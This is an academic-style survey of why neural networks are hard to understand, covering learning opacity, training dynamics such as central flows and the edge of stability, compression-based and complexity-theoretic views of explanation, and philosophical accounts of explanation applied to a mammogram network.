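Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl make the argument about training in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They use "learning opacity" to mean that researchers don't understand how the weights change during training or the phenomena that result. One such phenomenon is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered the training examples. Learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the final parameters.

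Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model in which a rule turns a system's state at one moment into its state at the next. The state is the complete set of weights, which are random before training. The rule is the training algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, and the training data are the system's environment. Training traces a path through the space of all possible weights. Wiesner and Ladyman's conditions for complexity fit this process better than they fit the finished network.

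Stein and Raidl then compare how each of three properties that scientists associate with complex systems limits understanding in nature and in machine learning.

| Property | What it makes difficult in natural science | What it makes difficult in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to initial conditions | Confirming that a model of the system is correct | Anticipating how training will go |
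| Feedback | Solving the equations, so that scientists rely on simulations they cannot fully follow | Developing a theory, so that researchers rely on experiments and statistics |
| Sensitivity to context | Finding one explanation that covers many cases | Anticipating the effect of a change in the data, and perhaps finding one explanation for many cases |

The difficulties differ because machine learning researchers have complete access to the system. They have the exact rule, the starting weights and the data, and can run the process again. A meteorologist has to work out the equations and can measure the atmosphere only roughly. If the weather is sensitive to small differences, a more accurate measurement may produce a worse forecast, so a bad forecast doesn't prove the equations are wrong.

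According to Stein and Raidl, researchers lack "pragmatic understanding". A person has this if they can anticipate the general character of a result without calculating it exactly, and can use this ability to get the result they want.

### Sensitivity to the starting weights

Sensitive dependence on initial conditions usually means sensitivity to the exact starting state, as in the logistic map. Stein and Raidl use the term differently, and say that the initialisation strategy matters most in training, rather than the exact starting weights. The strategy is the probability distribution that those weights come from.

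Stein and Raidl draw part of their evidence from *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010). They report that, for one common activation function, the error rate on test examples differed by up to 12 percentage points between two strategies for setting the network's initial weights. Both strategies picked weights at random from a fixed range, with every value equally likely, and only the range differed. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, in which a network learned under one strategy and failed to learn under another. Both strategies used bell-shaped distributions that differed in a single number.

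Changing one number in the distribution of a network's initial weights can move the starting state a long way. Doubling the variance, for example, makes all the weights larger in magnitude, typically by about 41 per cent. A different outcome after such a change is not sensitive dependence in the usual sense, which means that a tiny change in the starting state leads to a very different outcome.

The outcome can sometimes be predicted, too. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs, the starting weights have variance v, and the activation function turns negative sums into zero. The mean square of the sums is nv times the mean square of the inputs, and setting the negative half to zero reduces this to nv/2. If v is 1/n, the mean square halves at every layer, so after 30 layers the signals are about 33,000 times weaker. If v is 2/n, as He and colleagues proposed, the signals keep their strength, and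 researchers now often use this value. Stein and Raidl are right that practitioners guess many of their settings, but in this case they can use a few lines of algebra to predict which strategy will weaken the signals.

Training can also be sensitive in the usual sense. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They then blended the two sets of final weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If the loss is higher for the blends than for the two trained networks, training has taken the networks into separate regions of low loss.

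Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send the copies into different valleys. Small changes mattered much less once training was 0.5 per cent complete, and by the halfway point only very large changes could still separate the copies. In a simple chaotic system, the distance between the copies would grow exponentially, but here it did not. Wider, shallower networks and a slower start to training made the copies less likely to separate, but did not eliminate the effect.

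Kwok and colleagues chose the length of training so that networks would reach similar levels of performance. A tiny difference at the start can therefore determine which network training produces, with little effect on its accuracy. This sensitivity to initial conditions, present at least in the first moments of training, matters for explaining why a network has these weights and not others, but not for predicting whether it will learn to classify images.

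### Feedback through the loss

Training involves feedback because the slope that determines each weight's next step depends on all the current weights. Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the input and the correct answer are both 1, the loss might be (ab − 1)², and its slope with respect to a is 2b(ab − 1). With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a step size η of 0.1, one step of training raises a to 0.6. If b were 2 instead, the network's answer would already be correct, and training would leave a unchanged.

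Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback like this may be why researchers struggle to find a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change. They therefore run experiments and generalise from the results. Drawing on Herrmann and colleagues, Stein and Raidl list weaknesses of this approach: experimenters favour the results they hope for, concentrate on performance, leave important concepts vague, and use statistical tests whose assumptions seldom hold. Some findings could not be reproduced.

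These are real problems, but feedback alone does not make a theory of training impossible. If the training steps are very small, a² and b² in the two-weight network change at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. It starts at 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and training ends when ab = 1. We can solve these two equations to find that a ends at about 0.83 and b at about 1.20, without following the steps in between.

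Linear regression is an even clearer case. If a computer fits one by gradient descent, the slope of the error with respect to each coefficient generally depends on the other coefficients too, yet an exact formula gives the best fit. Feedback must combine with something else, such as nonlinear activation functions in many layers, to make a system mathematically intractable. Stein and Raidl do not specify the combination.

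### Sensitivity to the training data

Training has to be sensitive to the data, or a network could not learn different things from different examples. The order of the examples can matter too, as Søgaard also argued. Stein and Raidl cite a 2009 experiment in which a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new images depended on whether it first saw simpler shapes, such as squares and circles, and when it switched to the harder ones.

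Stein and Raidl give the example of a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. Researchers altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, then retrained the network. Its predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers sometimes cannot anticipate the effects of training data by looking at the data.

The details of that experiment weaken its connection with complex dynamics. The researchers retrained only the last layer of an already trained network, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression. The alteration barely changed the pixels, but it had a much larger effect on the numbers that the fixed earlier layers passed to the last one. Much of the sensitivity therefore came from those layers, not from the path that the weights took during training.

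The example was also favourable for the researchers, because all 30 test images showed the same dog and the training image they altered was ambiguous, containing both a dog and a fish. They used the slopes and curvature of the loss to calculate which changes to the training image would most increase the errors on the test images. A person could not have foreseen the result by eye. This method gives researchers the control that pragmatic understanding is supposed to provide, but it is not pragmatic understanding by Stein and Raidl's definition, because it requires a calculation.

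Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data also prevents researchers from finding general explanations of training. They know of no study that has checked whether an explanation of a training phenomenon still holds when the data or their order changes.

### Regularities at a coarser level

Stein and Raidl argue that the three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so that removing them would produce a different kind of learning. They conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible". This conclusion does not follow from the argument, so the "may" is important. Researchers might keep all three properties and still find a less detailed description of training that they can understand.

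Stein and Raidl partly accept this. They illustrate feedback with the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which more prey support more predators, which then reduce the number of prey. Nobody can calculate the fate of each animal, but biologists can describe how the two populations rise and fall. Stein and Raidl also suggest that finding the right level of detail for machine learning might be a promising way forward.

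They are less consistent when they say that learning opacity is not a matter of "cognitive limitation". Pragmatic understanding is the ability to anticipate a result without calculating it exactly, and whether someone has it depends partly on what they can do in their head. Someone who could run the training algorithm instantly in their head would not need shortcuts.

Scaling laws, the best-known regularities at a coarser level, are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In a simple version, the loss is A·C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89, largely regardless of the network's random starting weights. Developers can use such formulas to estimate how well a large model will do before they train it. Like an insurer's forecast of total deaths, the formulas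 predict an overall result without explaining any single case.

"Central flows" go further by describing the path the weights take, and they address a puzzle about gradient descent. Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped in one direction, L = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Each training step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so x swings from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, so each swing is larger than the last. The swings grow whenever the curvature is above 2/η, which is 200 here.

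Training tends to increase the largest curvature of a network's loss, called its sharpness, until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The weights then usually oscillate while the sharpness hovers around that limit, although one would expect them to diverge. Researchers call this condition the edge of stability.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explained this by averaging over the bounces instead of trying to predict each one. If the weights swing equally far to either side of a central path in the sharpest direction, the average gradient they encounter is approximately

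∇L + (σ²/2)∇S

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the central path, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Since training moves against the gradient, the second term pushes the weights towards places where the loss is less sharp. The swings are just large enough to keep the sharpness from rising above 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues tested the resulting equations on six kinds of network. The equations generally predicted the smoothed course of the loss, and the networks' outputs, over long stretches of training. They also provide the kind of understanding that Stein and Raidl say is missing, because someone who knows only the step size can say where the sharpness is likely to settle, and that halving the step size will double the limit. Stein and Raidl, however, cite this work as evidence that researchers struggle to describe how weights change.

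Feedback is what makes the sharpness predictable. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, showed that for a single sharp direction the process follows equations of the Lotka–Volterra type, the same type that Stein and Raidl use as their example of feedback. If s is the size of the swings and x = ηS − 2 measures how far the sharpness is above its limit, then

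ds/dt = xs  and  dx/dt = η(r − (η/2)cs²)

where r is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness and c measures how strongly the swings reduce it. When the sharpness is above the limit, the swings grow. Large swings bring the sharpness down, and the swings then shrink until it can rise again. Over a full cycle x averages zero, so the sharpness averages exactly 2/η, and s² averages 2r/(ηc).

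Regis and Chewi also extended central flows to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. They tested their equations for ordinary gradient descent on three networks with between about 30,000 and 157,000 parameters. The predicted path stayed more than ten times closer to the real one than the usual smooth approximation, although in one network the error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit. *Edge Flow* (2026) describes the bouncing with a different equation and also follows gradient descent well on an image network. The two predicted paths there were closer to each other than either was to the real one, so both models probably leave out some of the same details.

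All these tests used small networks and calculated each step from the whole training set. In practice, developers use small random batches, and Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether any single smooth path describes the average course of such training. The predictions are also less accurate when the step size is large, and nobody has proved when they hold. Solving the equations takes more computation than the training they describe, so they can help explain training but not replace it.

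Even so, central flows show that people can understand some of what a system does even while its sensitivity and feedback remain. This undermines the inference from "these properties are fundamental" to "the opacity is irreducible", at least for the phenomena that central flows cover. Other phenomena remain unexplained, including why training raises the sharpness.

Central flows also treat the loss as a black box. They predict how the weights will move given its shape, but do not explain what the network learns from its examples or what its layers do. They therefore leave in place most of Søgaard's training-opacity, as well as inference-opacity. A better theory of training might help researchers find out what a network has learned. But the complexity of training cannot by itself be why the network's outputs are hard to explain, because, as Søgaard pointed out, an identical network that got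 its weights by chance would be just as hard to explain.

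## The view that opacity comes from the length or cost of an explanation

If the history of training isn't what makes a network's outputs hard to explain, the difficulty must lie in describing the weights. Every accurate account of a network may be too long for a person to take in, or a short account may exist but take too much computation to find. People call both problems complexity, although they can occur separately. A table of a million coin tosses has no short description, but finding a long one takes no work because the table is one. The combination of Simon's safe is short but takes a very long search to find.

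### Whether a trained network has a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast a trained network with the program that trains it, as Creel does. People can understand the program but not the network, and Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the program can take fewer than 100 lines of code while the network has millions of weights. They argue that people have so far meaningfully understood only systems they can describe compactly.

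They illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but by their account a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a compact way to judge positions in Go. However many rules a Go manual gives, it will leave out others that would greatly improve a player's game.

Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be like those that play Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often carry them. No principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret even the smaller networks.

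The argument explains why nobody can survey everything a network has learned, but not why a single output is hard to understand. An encyclopedia can't be compressed into a page either, but a reader can still look up balloons. Facts in a network are hard to look up only if they are also mixed together, as in superposition, so length produces opacity only in combination with interaction.

Go is also a poor example of something incompressible. Its rules fit on a page, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, though it would take impractically long to run. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. If a short program can repeat that training exactly, that program is a short description of the trained network, which therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity despite its millions of weights. People lack a description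 of good play that is both short and quick to use.

### Measuring length in any language

Any measure of length can be gamed by inventing a language in which one word stands for the whole model. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Let ξ be a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the network's confidence that a picture shows a dog. The network then reduces to the rule "cat if ξ is below ½", which has one parameter.

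Scorzato blocks the trick by requiring a description to refer to things that people can measure. Networks have adversarial examples, which are pictures altered imperceptibly so that the network confidently gives the wrong answer. Two pictures that nobody can tell apart may therefore have different values of ξ, one near 0 and the other near 1. Scorzato concludes that ξ isn't measurable, so a description that uses ξ has to say how to calculate it from the picture.

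He defines a model's *epistemic complexity* as the length of the shortest formulation, in any language, of the assumptions needed to derive its results. These assumptions must include whatever connects the results to measurements. He defines interpretability as the inverse of this length, and intends it to be the same for everyone, whatever their skills.

On this definition, the number of steps in a calculation doesn't matter. Humphreys stressed the steps that nobody can follow, but Scorzato argues that a few equations determine those steps, and that a scientist who knows the equations knows the causes of the result. He estimates that stating the assumptions of a typical scientific model, including its background science, takes roughly 100 to 10,000 characters. Stating a neural network's assumptions takes far more. Nobody knows which details of training affect its predictions, so the assumptions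 have to include either all of its final weights or its starting weights and training data.

How much detail a description needs depends on which results someone wants to derive from it. In the experiment by Kwok and colleagues, changing one weight at the start of training led to a different network with similar accuracy. A description may need to include that weight if someone wants to derive every individual output, but probably doesn't if they only want to derive the accuracy.

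Scorzato acknowledges that he has shown only that the obvious shortcut fails, not that networks lack a short, measurable description. His definition would also count a Go network that trained against itself as highly interpretable, because the network follows from a short set of assumptions. Yet nobody could say why it prefers one move to another. Knowing the assumptions is not enough to explain its preferences, because it takes millions of games to get from one to the other.

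### What a shorter explanation has to get wrong

People usually accept some inaccuracy in exchange for brevity, as Søgaard's trade-off allows. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to ask how much inaccuracy they must accept. An explanation of a model f is another function g that approximates it. A number k stands for the reader's capacity, and g counts as interpretable if K(g) ≤ k. The *explanation error* is then the smallest error that any interpretable function can achieve:

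ε_f(k) = inf { E(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

Here E is the average or largest difference between the outputs of f and g, and "inf" means the lowest value that E can reach or approach.

Under Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, f and g differ on at least one input if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). This would contradict the assumption that g is simpler.

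The theorem guarantees at least one mistake, but one mistake may not matter. Suppose a model receives 30 yes-or-no features, so there are about a billion possible inputs. It answers "yes" if the first feature is present and "no" otherwise, except on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes about 21,000 bits for almost any choice of them, so the model's Kolmogorov complexity is high. Yet the rule "yes if the first feature is present, no otherwise" is wrong on fewer than one input in a million.

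For a table of coin tosses, however, a description much shorter than the table does little better than guessing. Both models satisfy the theorem. Whether a network has a useful short explanation depends on how quickly ε_f(k) falls as k grows, which the theorem doesn't determine.

Rao also sets an upper limit on the length of a description for smooth functions, whose output cannot change abruptly. One can describe such a function approximately by dividing the range of each input into steps and recording one output for every combination. With ten steps per input, three inputs need 1,000 recorded outputs and ten inputs need ten billion. Rao gives this as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the calculation only shows what length is always sufficient, and some smooth functions have much shorter descriptions. For example, one line exactly describes the average of ten inputs.

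### When compression explains

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also connect understanding with compression. A record of a pendulum's position over an hour fills a long table, but an equation and a starting position can reproduce it. Someone who has the equation can also predict positions that are not in the table. They add that some compressions explain nothing. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Whether a compression helps depends on the concepts a reader already has and on what the reader wants to do.

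Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording about compressing networks. A network that does well on new examples must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make compression possible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that grokking typically comes with a fall in description length. The two views are compatible because a network can learn regularities and still have to store many separate facts. Even if a network of 16 million bits were compressed by 90%, it would still fill about 100 pages of dense code.

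People must also be able to understand the shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. Compression does not guarantee that it is, since a network could rely on regularities for which people have no concepts.

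Failed attempts to compress a network don't show that it has no short description, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand. A theorem from the 1970s by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin limits what a proof based on Kolmogorov complexity could show. Suppose a fixed set of reliable axioms could prove that some particular object takes more than a million bits to describe. A short program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this kind and print the object. That program would describe the object in far fewer than a million bits, contradicting the proof.

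A counting argument shows that most long strings have no short description, but beyond a certain length nobody can prove this about a particular string. Researchers can prove that no short description exists when they consider only limited kinds of description. For example, they might show that no decision tree with fewer than 1,000 endpoints matches a certain model, but the model could still have a short explanation in some other form.

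### Questions about a single decision

Someone affected by a decision rarely needs a description of the whole model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about one output. The models take a list of features, each present or absent, and answer yes or no. If a journal's software rejects a manuscript, the author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or which features were enough for the rejection, whatever the other features were. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a *sufficient reason*.

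Suppose a lender's model considers whether an applicant has a steady income, savings and a guarantor, and it approves an applicant who has all three. The task is to find the smallest set of these features that guarantees approval.

If the model is linear, it might give two points for income and one each for savings and a guarantor, and approve anyone with at least two points. Income alone is then a sufficient reason, because she would still have two points without the others. A computer can find this reason without a search. It ranks her features by the points they contribute, fixes the highest and assumes the worst about the rest. If that isn't enough for approval, it fixes the next highest as well, and so on. This remains quick with thousands of features.

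A network could follow a stranger rule, such as approving people who have both income and savings or neither, and ignoring the guarantor. Income alone no longer guarantees approval, because the model would refuse her if she had no savings. Neither savings alone nor a guarantor alone guarantees it, but income and savings together do. Ranking the features one at a time doesn't reveal this. Without a shortcut, a computer has to try each set of features with every combination of values for the remaining ones. Three features give at most 3³ = 27 cases to check, but 30 features give about 206 trillion.

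Computer scientists sort problems into classes according to how the work grows in the worst case:

- A problem is in P if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
- An NP-complete problem has "yes" answers that a computer can check quickly when it has the right evidence. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method solves every case quickly.
- A coNP-complete problem is similar, but the quick check is for "no" answers. A single counterexample is enough.
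- A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.
- A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are, which is widely believed to be harder still.

Barceló and colleagues classified four questions for linear models, decision diagrams and multilayer networks. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. No path through the diagrams they studied tests the same feature twice.

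| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these features fix the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k features that fixes the output? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

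Networks are the hardest of the three for the first three questions, which fits their reputation. But whether linear models or decision diagrams are harder depends on the question. On the last question, linear models are in the same complexity class as networks, although a computer can quickly approximate the count well for a linear model and, under standard assumptions, cannot always do so for a network.

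The results for networks rely on a network's ability to imitate any logical formula. If φ turns negative numbers into zero and the inputs are 0 or 1, then φ(1 − x) computes "not x" and φ(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", so one can turn a formula into a network of similar size. Suppose the formula is false when all its variables are 0, so the network answers "no" to that input. The empty set of features fixes this answer only if nothing makes the formula true. A quick way to check this for every network could therefore also be used to determine whether any given formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

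Hardness by this measure can differ from what a person would find hard to explain. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree. Yet the answers on the path to an output already form a sufficient reason, and in a balanced tree the path is short enough to read out. It is hard to determine whether a shorter reason exists.

An answer can also be easy to compute but useless to a person. Suppose a linear model outputs "yes" if at least half of a million features are present, and an input has all of them. Every smallest sufficient reason lists 500,000 features, and a computer can produce one almost at once. A person would say that most of the features were present, which is a much better explanation, but it doesn't count as an answer because it isn't a list of features.

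### Finding circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a network, for example by searching for curve detectors in InceptionV1. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to automate such searches. In one version of the problem, a computer receives a network, an input and a number u, and has to find a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. A more demanding version requires the circuit to match the network on every possible input.

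Many of these problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, and some are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that for many of the problems, no quick method can guarantee even an approximate answer. An earlier paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), similarly showed that finding one kind of smallest circuit, or even getting within a certain factor of its size, is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

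Less ambitious searches can be quick. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards for a small circuit and illustrates them with a network of six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Part v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ copy x₁. Parts v₄ and v₅ output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network's output always equals x₂.

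| Standard | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit in a network of a million parts takes only about 20 checks. The computer puts the parts in order and looks for a point where removing one more part breaks the circuit. Such a point exists because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, and the computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range. Guaranteeing a locally minimal circuit by trying parts one at a time can take up to about a trillion checks. The quicker method gives a much weaker guarantee. In the example, the quasi-minimal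 circuit contains four parts it doesn't need.

Even a very small circuit may leave the mechanism unclear. In one example, the network contains two circuits that each match its output perfectly. In one circuit, part v₁ copies x₂. In the other, v₂ and v₄ together recover x₂ by cancelling x₁. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, which the smallest circuit does not necessarily do.

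Each check can also take a lot of computation. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues used verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is a stronger guarantee than sampling provides. Circuits that they found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. Their method worked on several image-recognition networks, though these were far smaller than today's language models.

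Other recent papers look for kinds of model that are easier to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies ensembles, which combine several models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) study models that calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up. Because the contributions are added, as in the linear lending model, a computer that knows how low each one could go can rank the inputs and find a smallest sufficient reason without trying every combination.

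### Whether trained networks are hard cases

A complexity class describes a family of problems whose size can grow without limit, not one particular network, so explaining Kimi K3.1 Pro can't itself be NP-hard. The theorems imply that, under the usual assumptions, no method is fast for every network, but some methods could still be fast for the networks that training produces.

The networks in these proofs encode logical puzzles, and developers have no reason to train a network to do that. One such puzzle, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use software to solve huge formulas that come from checking computer chips. The software can exploit structure in those formulas. Trained networks may have such structure too, which is a reason for caution in applying the proofs to them.

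Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for features that make models hard to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They also say that experiments suggest it gives a lower bound on the difficulty of real cases. A worst-case result cannot by itself set a lower bound for typical cases, so their claim depends on the experiments. These found that current methods often disagree or identify circuits that don't behave like the whole network, which could happen because the problem is hard or because the methods are poor.

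Unless P equals NP, the hardness results rule out a tool that quickly finds the smallest explanation for any network. A company that sold a fast explanation tool would therefore have to say which networks it works on, or admit that its answers are sometimes longer than necessary or wrong.

### When the reader is a machine

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a future AI might understand networks that people cannot. Length would be much less of an obstacle for a machine, which in Rao's terms has a larger k. A machine could store all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The Complexity Gap Theorem would still be true, but the machine would not need a shorter version because it could hold an exact copy. Scorzato's epistemic complexity would be the same for a machine as for a person, but it might no longer be too high. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism could also be false for people while a machine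 with different concepts understood the network well.

A machine with an exact copy of a network can predict every output without identifying which features determined it, as Creel's patient person could for a modest network, so storing a network is not the same as explaining it. If a network is a hard case, a faster machine makes little difference. A computer a million times faster could extend the exhaustive search in the lending example by only about 12 features in the same time. The claim that explanations take a lot of computation to find therefore applies to machines as well as people, but only for networks that are hard cases.

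A machine could also do the search and give the result to a person. Whether the person can check it depends on the question. If the result is that a rejected applicant would be approved with savings, anyone can run the model on both versions of the application and compare the outputs. If the result is that income and savings alone guaranteed an approval, one counterexample would disprove it, but confirming it might require trying every combination of the other features. Someone without the time or software to do that would have to trust the machine.

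## The view that complexity is the wrong explanation

Some philosophers think networks are opaque because of a kind of complexity, whether size, interaction or the effort needed to find an explanation. Others think complexity is the wrong explanation. Some of them argue that a complex network is no less explainable than a simple one. Some say that scientists can learn from a model they don't understand if they have evidence that it matches the world. Others say that networks are opaque because the numbers inside them don't represent anything people recognise.

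### Whether complexity makes a network unexplainable

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that adding complexity to an explanation of something does not make that thing any less explainable. They call this the *indefeasibility thesis*, and they reject the common assumption that more complex AI systems are less explainable. People often combine that assumption with another, that more accurate systems have to be more complex.

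Suppose a magnet pulls a steel ball across a table. A simple explanation combines the law that magnets attract iron and steel with the fact that someone brought a magnet near the ball. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones about magnetic force, friction and motion, and add measurements of the distance and the surface. The new explanation would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow logically from laws and facts. If following from laws and facts is what makes something explained, the longer version is an explanation too.

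Erasmus and colleagues make the same argument for four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. They apply each account to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The 18-layer network puts each image into one of four categories, from fatty to dense. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. In tests on 8,977 others, it agreed with expert ratings 77 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 90 per cent when a hospital tried it.

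| Account | What makes something an explanation | How it applies to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | The result follows logically from facts and at least one law | The pixel values, all the weights and the rule "choose the most probable category" together entail the rating |
| Inductive-statistical | Facts and a statistical law make the result probable | Details of the training and the training images make it probable that the ratings are accurate |
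| Causal-mechanical | It cites the causal processes and interactions that led to the result | The image enters the first layer, and units pass signals to one another until the last layer gives a rating |
| New mechanist | It shows which parts and activities regularly produce the result | The parts are units and layers, and their activity is receiving and sending signals |

The statistical account fits the thesis least well. Erasmus and colleagues say that a mutated BRCA1 gene could not explain a patient's breast cancer if it made the cancer less likely. An extra fact can therefore spoil a statistical explanation by lowering the probability of the result. They reply that the explanation would be less successful, but the result would be no less explainable. They could also say that the problem is the content of the extra fact, not the larger number of facts.

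They also consider Bechtel and Richardson's worry that some systems have parts too dependent on one another to study separately. They answer that the worry doesn't apply to networks, because anyone can describe a network's units and connections. But every unit does much the same arithmetic, and listing these operations doesn't show what any unit contributes to recognising dense tissue.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is understanding. To understand something, a person must both have an explanation of it and grasp that explanation. Whether they can grasp it depends partly on who they are, so an engineer may grasp an explanation that a radiologist cannot. The proposed remedy is interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|, someone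 who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler rule that the output equals x. Widely used tools such as LIME and SHAP do something similar when they fit a simple model to a network's behaviour near a single input.

### Whether a list of weights is an explanation

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis for these four accounts but points out that they omit a fifth, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. A set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and places stricter limits on what can fill the blanks in each pattern. Newton's laws do well on all three counts, since a few equations about masses, positions and velocities cover planets, cannonballs and tides.

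The mammogram network's patterns are strict, because only numbers taken from an image can fill the blanks. But they apply only to breast images, and they need a separate premise for every weight, of which a standard network of this design has about 11 million. Prasetya concludes that, on Kitcher's account, this kind of complexity does make something less explainable.

In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply that an explanation is still an explanation even if it unifies less. Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments, and Prasetya grants that complexity doesn't harm deductive arguments. They add that unification is a virtue of whole theories, not of single explanations, and that AI research has some unification. Gradient descent trains many kinds of network, and the mammogram network's design can also be used to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

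How well this works depends on how strictly one reads Kitcher. On a strict reading, an argument is an explanation only if it belongs to the set that best unifies our beliefs, so a derivation from 11 million weights probably isn't one. The examples from AI research don't help much. Gradient descent unifies facts about how networks learn, but a radiologist can't use it to explain why the network rated a particular image as dense.

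In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues more generally that the claim that opaque systems are explainable is "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true account of what produced the output.

Part of his case for the second half is weak. He says nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. But even if the data don't determine which weights training produces, the developers have those weights on file and can read them with a computer.

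He is more convincing about laws. Carl Hempel, who devised the deductive and statistical accounts of explanation, held that a finite list of particular facts isn't a law, and the network's weights are facts about one object. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the weights define a rule for every possible image, including images the network has never received. But the rule holds only for this network, and training again from different starting weights would generally produce a different rule.

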